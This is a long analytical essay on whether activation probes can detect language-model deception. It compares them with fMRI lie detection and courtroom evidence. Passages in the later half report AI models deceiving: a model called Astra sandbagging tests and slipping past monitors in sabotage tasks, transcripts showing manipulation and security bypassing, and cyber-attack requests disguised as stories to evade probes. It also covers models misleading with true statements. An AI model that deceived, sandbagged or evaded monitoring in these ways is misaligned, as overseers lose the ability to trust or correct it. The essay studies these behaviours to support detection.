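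Head movement is useful to someone who only wants to predict the ratings, as long as it accompanies them, but it is a confound for someone studying the brain. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) counts decoding's sensitivity to unrelated activity as a problem, but it is an advantage for prediction.

### When noise helps a classifier

The two purposes also differ in what counts as noise. In a conventional analysis, the signal is the difference between the average responses to two conditions, and the remaining variability is noise. A decoder can use anything that helps it tell the conditions apart, including that variability.

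Suppose that a voxel's average response is 0 in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in condition A and 2 in condition B. A classifier that answers "A" when the response is below 1 and "B" when it is above 1 is right on 98 per cent of A trials and 31 per cent of B trials, or 64 per cent on average. This is useful for prediction, but the extra variability in B might come from head movement, or just from estimating the response to B from fewer trials.

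Hebart and Baker say that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also rises above chance in such cases. It does if researchers calculate it from the classifier's yes-or-no answers, but not if they use continuous scores, as probe studies usually do. When the A and B scores are symmetrical about the same average, a random B trial is as likely to score below a random A trial as above it, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

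Noise can also make a classifier fail in a new setting. In the earlier two-voxel example, x₁ = s + e and x₂ = e, so the weights (1, −1) recovered the signal s exactly. If the noise in the second voxel changes sign in the new setting, so that x₂ = −e, the same weights give

x₁ − x₂ = s + 2e

If s is +1 or −1 and e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy falls from 100 to 69 per cent, although the signal has not changed. A classifier retrained in the new setting would learn the weights (1, 1) and regain 100 per cent accuracy. Hebart and Baker conclude that a classifier transfers only if the noise it relies on is as stable as the signal. A change in the noise alone could make an honesty probe fail on a new format.

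How useful a given accuracy is depends on whether the goal is explanation or prediction. A decoder that is right on 55 per cent of 2,000 independent trials is more than four standard errors above chance, which may interest a neuroscientist but is too inaccurate for an alarm. Accuracy also depends on how much data researchers average before they classify. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 on single tokens would reach 0.99 if its scores were averaged over 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed noise. Noise across real tokens is not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be large without any change in how the model represents deception.

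### What brain–machine interfaces show

Brain–machine interfaces are the clearest case of successful prediction without explanation. They decode brain activity into commands that move a computer cursor or a prosthetic limb. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the engineers who build them pay little attention to whether the decoder resembles anything the brain does, and infer nothing about neural function from its success. Ritchie and colleagues think neuroscientists who rely on decodability alone usually have no better grounds for drawing conclusions about neural function.

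The developer's objection is therefore right in many respects. An alarm depends only on the correlation between its signal and deception, so its developer can ignore the decoder's dictum and use a nonlinear probe, weights that nobody can interpret, or a signal that the model never uses.

That correlation has to hold where the alarm will run, and failures are harder to detect and correct there than with a prosthetic limb. A patient sees at once when the cursor goes left instead of right, and engineers can recalibrate the decoder for that patient and task. A lie that a probe misses usually goes unnoticed. Developers also can't collect many examples of the deception they fear most, so they have to test the probe on something else.

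Hebart and Baker note that knowing the source of the information helps when it isn't yet clear whether that source will be present in all the relevant cases. So explanation can be useful even to someone who only wants to predict.

### A cue that disappears in deployment

In an invented example, every deceptive reply in a probe's validation data follows a request to play a role, and no honest reply does. The probe detects only role-play. It flags 95 per cent of replies given in a role and 1 per cent of the rest, so it appears to catch 95 per cent of deception with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In deployment, the model sometimes deceives users without role-play to hide its mistakes, while other users openly ask it to play characters.

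| Setting | Kind of reply | Number | Share flagged (%) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Deceptive, in a role | 1,000 | 95 | 950 |
| Validation | Honest, no role | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Deployment | Deceptive, no role | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment | Honest, in a role | 5,000 | 95 | 4,750 |
| Deployment | Honest, no role | 94,900 | 1 | 949 |

Only 1 of the 5,700 flags in deployment is correct. Most flags were also wrong in the earlier example with fiction, because deception was rare and the probe raised false alarms, but it still caught 95 per cent of the deception. Here it catches 1 per cent of deceptive replies and flags 5.7 per cent of honest ones, so a flagged reply is less likely to be deceptive than an unflagged one.

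If a share r of the deceptive replies in deployment did involve role-play, the probe would catch

0.95r + 0.01(1 − r)

of the deception. To catch half of it, r would have to be at least 0.52. The developer can't estimate r from the validation data, where it is 1 by design.

The developer would soon notice the false alarms, but not the 99 missed lies. If the developer raised the threshold until the false alarms stopped, the probe would hardly ever fire, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model rarely lies.

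A test of whether the model uses the cue might not have revealed the problem. In validation, the request to play a role causes the model to deceive, so removing the cue from its activations might well stop the deception. The cue fails in deployment because the model deceives there for another reason. Tests of use are therefore most informative about deployment when researchers run them on deception with the same cause.

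A correlate that the model doesn't use is even less secure, because further training could remove it without making the model less deceptive. Each new version of the model also has new weights, so developers have to retest the probe and probably retrain it.

### Detecting cyber attacks in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind builds probes for prediction. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The probes cover users' inputs but not the model's answers. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in publicly available versions of Gemini.

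The researchers were mainly concerned with differences between the training data and real use. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but users can submit whole code repositories, and the long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If the harmful request takes up 50 tokens, it contributes less than 1/18,000 of that average, and the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it too missed most of the long attacks. (The paper says at one point that attention probes fire too often on long inputs, but its main results show no false alarms there and 88 per cent of attacks missed.)

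Taking the highest score of any token avoids the dilution but creates the multiple-comparisons problem that the dead salmon study demonstrated. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, an input of 900,000 tokens would trigger it about 59 per cent of the time. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 44 per cent of harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average.

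| Error (%) | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
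| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The new design nearly eliminated the failure on long inputs without training on long inputs. Training an attention probe directly on them worked about as well, but training cost 22 times as much. The other failures were harder to remove. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included attacks of that kind. It also missed more than two fifths of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

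In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any of the probes, although the team says in places that its best probes outperform language models. The probes' clearer advantage is that they are cheaper to run. The team also combined the two methods, using the probe's result for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of inputs, to Flash. This had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

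Several of these practices follow from the predictive purpose. The team deliberately tested on data that differed from the training data, reported errors separately for each kind of input, and used separate validation data to choose thresholds. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and chose among the results by validation score, which avoids double dipping. Their conclusions are about errors and cost, not about how Gemini represents a cyber attack.

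### Probes for topics and probes for honesty

A probe for cyber attacks and a probe for honesty can use the same mathematics, but success with the first is weak evidence that the second will work. The text of a prompt mostly determines whether it is a request for help with an attack, so security experts can label examples by reading them, and developers can write as many more as they need. An answer's honesty depends partly on the model's beliefs and aims, which a reader may be unable to check.

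The two kinds of probe also face different threats. Users who want help with an attack will rephrase their requests until one gets past the probe, and the failures on disguised attacks show how well that can work. With an honesty probe, the monitored model itself may change, because later training can alter both its behaviour and the activations the probe relies on.

The activation classifiers that AI laboratories have reported using in their products mostly detect topics. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. It also describes a separate system of classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of a newer model, Astra, for unauthorised behaviour and can stop its work. Anthropic has classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers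 on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 detect what the models are being used for, not whether their answers are honest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought are important. Honesty probes are an obvious candidate, but the finding shows only that they are needed and doesn't establish that they work.

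Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists honesty tests, including questions with false premises, separately from its analysis of the model's internal activity. Unofficial notes on the card, *White-Box Interpretability*, describe an automated search of training transcripts that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many narrower components. The search flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity reached its 99th percentile, and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

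This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading. But a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1 per cent of the material used to set it, whether deception is common or absent, so we can't tell from the number of flags how often the model deceives. Evidence of manipulation has to come from reading the transcripts.

### What each purpose requires

Both purposes require fresh test data, but they differ in most other respects.

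| Check | For an alarm | For a claim about how the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High enough to be useful at the chosen threshold | Reliably above a suitable null model |
| Confounds | Tolerable if they accompany deception wherever the alarm runs | Researchers must rule them out |
| Base rate and false alarms for each kind of text | Needed to interpret a flag | Not needed |
| Tests of whether the model uses the signal | Optional, but helpful when developers can't sample the relevant deception | Essential |
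| Testing after release | Needed whenever the model or its users change | Needed only to extend the claim to a new model |

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) likewise tie any claim about what brain activity represents to the brain's later use of that activity. A developer who only wants a probe to show which replies to review can skip testing whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

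Explanation is harder to skip when a developer treats the absence of flags as evidence that a model is honest. Suppose the developer in the role-play example blocked all role-play requests. The probe would then flag 1 per cent of honest replies and 1 per cent of deceptive ones, so a reply without a flag would be no more likely to be honest than any other. To rely on the absence of flags, the developer needs evidence that the probe would flag the kind of deception in question. That evidence could come from realistic examples, or from an explanation of how the model deceives that also applies to cases nobody has yet observed.

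## Lie detection by brain imaging

Lie detection with fMRI is the closest precedent for honesty probes. Its researchers also lacked realistic examples of deception, and most of them studied lies they had instructed people to tell. Two companies were nevertheless selling the method by 2006, and lawyers soon tried to use the results in court.

### Cards, rings and watches

In one of the earliest experiments, participants received two playing cards and then viewed a series of cards in the scanner. The researchers told them to deny having one and admit having the other, then compared brain activity during the lie with activity during the truthful answer. Kozel and colleagues made the task slightly more realistic with a mock theft. Each participant took either a ring or a watch from a drawer, hid it in a locker, and then denied in the scanner having taken either, so one denial was a lie and the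 other was true.

The accuracies were high enough to attract customers. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016), a briefing for lawyers and judges, gives a range of 71 to 90 per cent for three mock-theft experiments. But most studies of deception reported only differences averaged over many people and trials, which are weak evidence about any one person. Suppose that lying raises the signal in some brain region on average, and that this average is half the standard deviation of the effect across people. With 30 participants, the increase would be significant at about p = 0.01, yet in 31 per cent of people the signal would be lower for lies than for truths.

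Different laboratories did find some of the same regions active during lies. Wagner and colleagues reproduce a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons between lying and telling the truth, from 23 studies. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobe and the anterior insula were more active during lies in more of the comparisons than chance would explain. However, no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

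Only two early studies tried to classify single answers, with accuracies of 78 and 88 per cent. Both used the same data, in which participants made one of the button presses much more often on lie trials than on truth trials. The classifiers may therefore have distinguished a common movement from a rare one.

False alarms were another problem. In one of Kozel and colleagues' experiments, the method detected everyone who had committed a mock crime, but it also classed 67 per cent of the innocent participants as deceptive. A "deceptive" result was only 1.5 times as likely from a guilty participant as from an innocent one. The researchers tested only people whom the method had classified correctly in an earlier task (25 out of 36), so the method might have done worse on everyone else.

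### Effort, memory and attention

The regions in the meta-analysis also help people plan, hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress a response. Lying usually requires all of these, so the activity could reflect mental effort instead of deception. This is Poldrack's objection to reverse inference.

Two experiments suggest the confound was real, because similar activity appeared when participants were not lying. Hakun and colleagues had three people choose a number between three and eight, then watch a series of numbers. In all three, frontal and parietal areas responded more to the chosen number, whether the participants had to lie about it or only look at it. Gamer and colleagues had participants memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any picture appeared. The memorised items produced more activity in frontal and insular areas that earlier studies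 had linked to lying.

In a mock theft, the participant remembers handling the stolen ring but not the watch. A scan could identify the ring because it is familiar and important to the participant, even if the participant said nothing about it. An innocent witness who had seen the ring might produce the same result.

Effort is also an unreliable sign of lying. People expecting an interrogation can rehearse a lie until it comes easily, and an early fMRI study found that memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in nearly every region it examined. Telling a painful truth, by contrast, may take a lot of effort. Accuracy measured in cooperative participants also did not hold for uncooperative ones.

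Many researchers doubt that these experiments studied lying at all, because a participant told to deny having a card is following instructions, and the researcher knows the truth. To study dishonesty that people choose, researchers have to give participants a reason to lie and let them decide whether to do so.

### Cheating on coin flips

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, told 35 people they were in a study of paranormal ability. They predicted the outcomes of computerised coin flips, winning money when they were right and losing it when they were wrong. On some trials they recorded their prediction in advance, while on others they only reported afterwards whether it had been correct, so they could easily cheat.

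Nobody can correctly predict more than half the tosses of a fair coin in the long run. Fourteen participants claimed correct predictions on at least 69 per cent of the trials where they could cheat, too often to be luck (p < 0.001 for each). Greene and Paxton classed them as dishonest. They classed the 14 participants who claimed the lowest accuracy, 52 per cent on average, as honest, and the remaining seven as ambiguous.

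The honest group showed no more activity when they reported a loss they could have hidden than when they reported one they had no chance to hide. They took no longer to respond either. These results suggest that they were not struggling against temptation.

In the dishonest group, regions involved in cognitive control were more active when cheating was possible. The increase was most widespread when these participants truthfully reported a loss. They took 800 milliseconds on average to report a loss when they could have cheated, compared with 611 when they could not. A lie detector that relied on frontal activity might therefore have flagged the honest answers of people who lied on other trials.

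The experiment shows who cheated but not on which trials. The dishonest group claimed to have won 84 per cent of the time. If they really won half of their trials, then out of every 100 they reported 50 true wins, 34 false wins and 16 losses. The researchers could not tell the true wins from the false ones. A decoder trained with "reported win" as the label for a lie would therefore have the wrong label on about 60 per cent of the reported wins (50 of 84).

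Greene and Paxton also reported that brain activity and response times accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in how often people claimed to win. This figure is probably much too high. They started with 20 variables, and in a sample of 35 people, 20 variables of pure noise would on average account for about 59 per cent of the variance before a researcher dropped any of them. The brain regions also came from earlier comparisons within the dishonest group, so the analysis involved some double dipping.

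In a later study, Speer and colleagues did predict cheating on individual trials. According to *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the study, more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus went with less cheating among people who cheated often, but more cheating among people who were usually honest. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer and colleagues argue that people need cognitive control to depart from their usual behaviour, whether that is honest or dishonest.

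If so, a detector based on this region and trained on frequent cheaters would give reversed results in honest people. Kumar's probe for instructed lies failed similarly on a different dataset, where it gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

### A game with lies and a game without

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024) is the most careful test of whether a decoder detects deception or something that accompanies it. Lee, Niu and colleagues scanned people playing two games that differed only in the messages available.

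In both games, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with another player. One option might give the participant $10 and the other player $7, while the second reversed the amounts. The other player had to choose without seeing the amounts, and the participant could only send advice. The researchers said players followed such advice 78 per cent of the time.

In the deception game, the participant sent a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which was either true or false. Recommending the option that paid the participant more always required a lie, so every lie was also selfish. In the control game, the message was "I prefer that you choose option A", which the researchers treated as neither true nor false, so a participant could be just as selfish without lying.

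The wording affected how often participants recommended the selfish option, which they did 54.6 per cent of the time when this meant lying and 61.9 per cent when it did not. Those who lied most in one game were not reliably the most selfish in the other.

Lee and colleagues recruited 40 people and excluded seven who had made nearly the same choice every time. They trained a linear decoder on whole-brain activity recorded while 32 of the remaining 33 played the deception game, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. Given two images of a person's brain activity, one averaged over their lies and one over their honest messages, the decoder correctly identified the lies for 26 of the 33 people (78.8 per cent). On single trials, where the signal is much noisier, its AUROC was 0.566.

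Both results were significantly above chance, and many earlier studies would have ended there. But when the researchers applied the same decoder to the control game, it separated selfish from generous messages for 69.7 per cent of people (23 out of 33), with an AUROC of 0.554 on single trials. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for lies. The decoder also could not distinguish lies from selfish messages that involved no lie. Much of what it had learned was evidently common to both games, such as self-interest or discomfort at breaking a social norm.

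### Removing selfishness from the decoder

The researchers then tried to remove the shared signal. They compared four methods, and the one that worked best, which they call dual-goal tuning, changes the decoder's weights directly. Let b be the original weights, and let C list how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

b′ = b − λ [(C·b) / (C·C)] C

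With λ = 1, b′·C is zero, so the decoder's scores no longer vary with selfishness in the control data used for the correction. The researchers adjusted λ so that the scores would vary as little as possible with selfishness in new people.

Suppose selfishness raises the signal in two voxels by (1, 1), and deception adds (1, 0). Lies are both selfish and deceptive, so they raise the signal by (2, 1), and a difference-of-means decoder would use the weights (2, 1). A selfish but truthful message then raises the score by 3. The correction with λ = 1 gives the weights (0.5, −0.5). Selfishness now raises the score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while a lie still raises it by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

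This example also shows why simply removing the confounded voxels worked badly. Both voxels respond to selfishness, so removing them would also discard the signal for deception. The correction also weakens the signal relative to the noise. If each voxel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the effect of a lie falls from 2.2 to 0.7 times the standard deviation of the noise in the score.

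In the real data the loss was small:

| Test on single trials | Original decoder | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against honest messages (AUROC) | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Correlation of score with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish messages without a lie (AUROC) | Not above chance | 0.533 |

The correction also changed which brain regions seemed to predict lies. Part of the visual cortex had predicted them well but no longer did. The superior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to deception, still predicted them.

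An AUROC of 0.533 is significantly above chance but far too low for a lie detector. The result supports the more modest claim that brain activity contains some information about lying in this game that selfishness doesn't explain.

This information may not concern deception itself. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game required participants to work out whether a message was true, so activity in some regions may reflect that extra work. The lies and the selfish messages also came from different games, so a decoder could separate them partly by any general difference between the games. Comparing honest messages from the deception game with generous messages from the other would test this, because a decoder that detects only lies should score them about equally.

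A single control game can remove only the confounds it contains. The participants were young (21 years old on average), and the researchers decided what the lies would be, though participants chose when to tell them. Nobody has shown that the corrected decoder works on lies people make up themselves, or on people with more at stake than a small bonus.

### The scans of Lorne Semrau

American courts had to evaluate such evidence long before this experiment. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies providing psychiatric care in nursing homes, was charged with defrauding Medicare by billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said he had made the billing decisions in good faith. His lawyer approached Cephos, a company selling fMRI lie detection, and its chief executive, Steven Laken, offered to test Semrau and testify for free.

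According to Stranch's (2012) opinion for the federal appeal court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, on-screen instructions in each scan told Semrau when to answer the questions about his billing truthfully and when to lie. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, Cephos compared activity in three brain regions under the two instructions and assumed that the regions would be more active when Semrau lied. If they were less active during his denials, the company concluded that the denials were true.

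Laken scanned Semrau twice on 30 December 2009. The first scan, about the billing codes, gave the result "not deceptive", and the second, about charges for a particular medical test, gave "deceptive". Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and repeated that scan two weeks later with shorter questions. The result was then "not deceptive".

The error rates made these results hard to interpret. Laken testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem", in which 60 to 70 per cent of truthful people appeared to be lying. He also cited a study in which truthful people were classified as truthful only 6 per cent of the time, and used this figure to discount the failed scan. But if that rate had applied to Semrau's scans, his two passes would have been surprising even if he was truthful, because a truthful person would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of passing at least two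 of three independent scans. If truthful people failed 65 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 28 per cent.

Laken's report also said that a positive result from someone claiming to tell the truth was accurate only 6 per cent of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, replied that the data did not justify giving a person who failed a 6 per cent chance of lying. He was right, because the figure was the share of truthful people who pass and took no account of the base rate of lying. If half were liars and all of them failed, about 52 per cent of the people who failed would be lying. (The commentator in *More on Semrau* (2012) thought that the court's opinion could have been clearer about which error rate applied to what.)

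Laken described a "not deceptive" result as 100 per cent accurate, which would require that no liar ever passes. Small laboratory studies can't establish this. Even if all 10 liars in a study were caught, the true share of liars who pass could be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A magistrate judge recommended excluding the evidence, the trial judge agreed, and the appeal court upheld the decision in September 2012. Under the rule on expert testimony, courts consider whether a method has been tested and reviewed, its error rate, the standards for its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. The magistrate judge accepted that researchers had tested the method in the laboratory and published the results. But nobody knew its error rate for real accusations, there were no standards for using it, and scientists did not generally accept it. Semrau was also 63,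 while the participants in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50.

The third scan also counted against him. Stranch objected that a high false-positive rate could justify retesting anyone until they passed. If a liar has a 10 per cent chance of passing each scan, the chance of passing at least one of three independent scans is 27 per cent. Retesting until someone passes resembles training a probe at many layers and reporting the best one.

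The court also had separate grounds to exclude the scans, under the rule against evidence that is more prejudicial or confusing than useful. The prosecution had not known about the tests, so Semrau risked nothing by taking them, and lie detection might interfere with the jury's job of judging witnesses' credibility. Laken also conceded that the scans could not show whether any particular answer was true. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of healthcare fraud and acquitted him on most of the others. Stranch noted that a general result of "not deceptive" was compatible with that verdict.

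Some uncertainty would remain even with better experiments. Only Semrau knew whether he had intended to commit fraud, so nobody could check the scans against the truth. Laken himself asked what the "real world baseline truth" was. Moriarty (2026) urges courts to ask whether researchers have tested fMRI lie detection in the real world, but such a test is possible only when someone can independently establish who lied.

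### From laboratory lies to strategic deception

A language model instructed to deceive has the same kind of task as the participants in early fMRI studies. It produces a falsehood because someone asked for one, and that person knows it is false. Strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal, corresponds to the lies that investigators want to detect. Semrau's scans also had the form of a contrast pair, since he answered the same questions under an instruction to lie and under an instruction to tell the truth.

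The fMRI studies therefore give reason to doubt that a probe trained on instructed lies will detect strategic ones, but they can't show that it will fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on instructed statements about facts, and it did transfer to concealed insider trading, which is more than any early fMRI lie detector achieved.

Liars' Bench (2025), which Natarajan and colleagues used in part, allows comparison between kinds of lie because its datasets vary the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief the lie contradicts. Existing detectors, including probes, consistently missed some kinds, especially those where no one could tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later probes did better on such lies in most of the models they tested, but a good average can still hide a kind of lie that probes miss.

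Language models are much easier to study than people. Researchers have full access to a model's activations and can test a probe on the same model it will monitor, whereas Cephos had to extrapolate from younger volunteers to Semrau. Researchers can also repeat a conversation and change only the model's reason to lie.

Lee and colleagues' control game would be easy to adapt. The model trained to promote Bird Labs could recommend the company by making false claims about it in one set of conversations, and say openly in another that it would prefer the customer to choose Bird Labs. A probe that scored both sets as deceptive would be detecting the goal or the sales pitch. The researcher could then correct the probe's weights with the same formula, using activations in place of voxels, and test the corrected probe on a third kind of promotion.

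### Finding examples known to be deceptive

It can be harder to establish what a model believes or intends than what a person believes or intends. The participants in the coin-flip experiment made a prediction and knew whether it was right. If a researcher asks a language model to make a private prediction and later report whether it was correct, the model may never have settled on one, and then there is no fact for it to lie about. People who have lied can also confess, and their confession may lead to documents or witnesses. A model's confession is more text from the same model and may also be false.

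To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field does not yet have enough of these examples. They think the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own.

When researchers train a model to hide a goal, their labels are fairly secure because they know the goal in advance. However, a model that learned to deceive as a side effect of ordinary training might do so differently from one deliberately trained to deceive. In the mock theft, the researchers likewise knew who had taken the ring because they had arranged the theft, so that experiment had the same weakness.

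Logs of a model's actions provide labels for less artificial cases. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it did not, the report is false. But the log can't show whether the report was deceptive, because the agent may have lost track of what it had done rather than hidden the omission.

Researchers could also borrow Greene and Paxton's method and look for false answers that are too frequent to all be honest mistakes. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of a set of questions incorrectly, but 30 per cent when it gains something from a wrong answer. If the rate of honest mistakes stays the same, about two thirds of the false answers in the second case are due to the incentive, though the researcher can't tell which ones.

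Using all of these false answers as examples of deception would favour the wrong probe. A perfect deception detector would give the honest mistakes, which are a third of the false answers, the same range of scores as true answers, so its AUROC would be only 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83. A probe that detected any false answer, deceptive or not, would score 1.

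## What evidence of honesty or intent would require

The two detectors in that comparison could both work perfectly and still disagree, because one detects deception and the other detects any false answer. Researchers have to say exactly what a probe is meant to detect before they can judge whether it works.

### False statements, lies and deception

A false statement is one that does not fit the facts. A fact-checker can settle the matter without looking at any activations.

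Saying something false is different from saying something one believes to be false. If a model wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia but answered "Canberra", its answer would be true even though the model believed it was false.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. An actor who says "I killed the king" on stage believes the sentence is false but isn't lying, because the line isn't an assertion. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition from Liars' Bench and takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. Many philosophers add that a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement.

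Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives two definitions of deception. On the traditional one, a deceiver deliberately leads someone to believe something false that the deceiver also believes is false. The other, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, is for systems that may have no beliefs or intentions. It counts behaviour as deceptive if it causes or sustains false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. Neither definition requires a false statement, but both require that someone ends up with a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Their definition suits monitoring better because it includes failed attempts.

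| Target | Internal states it presupposes | Could one probe score establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | None | No, but checking the facts could |
| Statement the speaker believes false | A belief about the subject | Yes, if other evidence shows that the probe reads the model's beliefs |
| Lie | The same belief and, on many definitions, an intention that the listener accept the statement | No, because the speaker must also be asserting the statement |
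| Deception without a false statement | A belief about the subject, an expectation of what the listener will conclude, and a goal which that conclusion serves | No, because it depends on several states and on the listener |
| Intent to deceive | A goal that makes the speaker choose its words for the false belief they will cause | No, because it depends on what the speaker would do in other situations |

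### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks a model to play a poisoner, and the character says that the wine is safe. The model may well represent this as false, but it deceives nobody, because the user asked for the story. A probe for believed falsehoods would be right to fire, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a sign of deception. If the role came from an instruction that the user could not see, the same sentence might mislead the user. Even then, Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model is trying to create a false belief or just playing a part. Conversely, a model could mislead the user by switching to a character that doesn't know the answer, even though, in a phrase Al Zami and colleagues quote, "no persona is ever lying".

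A model that repeats a misconception from its training makes a false statement but doesn't lie. A probe that reads beliefs should score the statement as sincere, but anyone who grades the probe against the facts will count that correct score as an error. Smith and colleagues also found that some prompts appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere both times.

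The third case is a model that misleads with true statements. Berger's example is the testimony of Mr Bronston, who had once held personal accounts in Swiss banks. When asked in court whether he had ever had any, he replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had one himself.

Berger tested whether language models can do the same. For each of 97 questions, the models chose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, they could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The models were given two worked examples and were told to deceive without lying. Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing.

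Berger also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using either isolated statements or the same statements presented as answers to questions. He then applied the probes to all three kinds of answer.

| Model | Training data | Lies flagged (%) | Misleading truths flagged (%) | Honest answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Isolated statements | 84 | 54 | 23 |
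| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers to questions | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Isolated statements | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Answers to questions | 80 | 64 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Isolated statements | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | Answers to questions | 65 | 82 | 19 |

The probes trained on isolated statements missed about half of the misleading truths. Those trained on answers to questions did better, and Berger suggests that they may detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But the misleading answers were also bad answers, since they didn't say what the hippopotamus eats. A probe trained on right and wrong answers might flag any bad answer. Adding true but irrelevant answers that mislead nobody would test this. The experiment also can't show that the probes detect intent, because Berger supplied the answers and the models only read them.

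Berger proposes training probes to detect what a model represents its listener as believing. A monitor could then flag any statement the model expects to leave the listener with a false belief. He hopes this would capture all and only cases of deception, which seems too optimistic. A model that has to keep a merger confidential may foresee that its refusal to comment will lead a user to conclude that no merger is planned, even though it isn't refusing in order to cause that belief.

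### Harding's conditions for representation

All of these targets except the false statement require a model to represent something, such as whether a statement is true. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property.

The first condition is information, meaning that the activations must carry information about the property. Harding tests it with a probe on fresh data. Let Z be the label, h the activation, and L the probe's average loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Then

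I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, and I(Z; h) is the information the activation carries about the label. If half the examples are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A probe that fails shows nothing, because a better one might succeed.

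Brain decoders already met this condition, and critics of the decoder's dictum objected that meeting it is not enough. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. We don't infer that the tree represents its age, because nothing in the tree uses the rings to track it.

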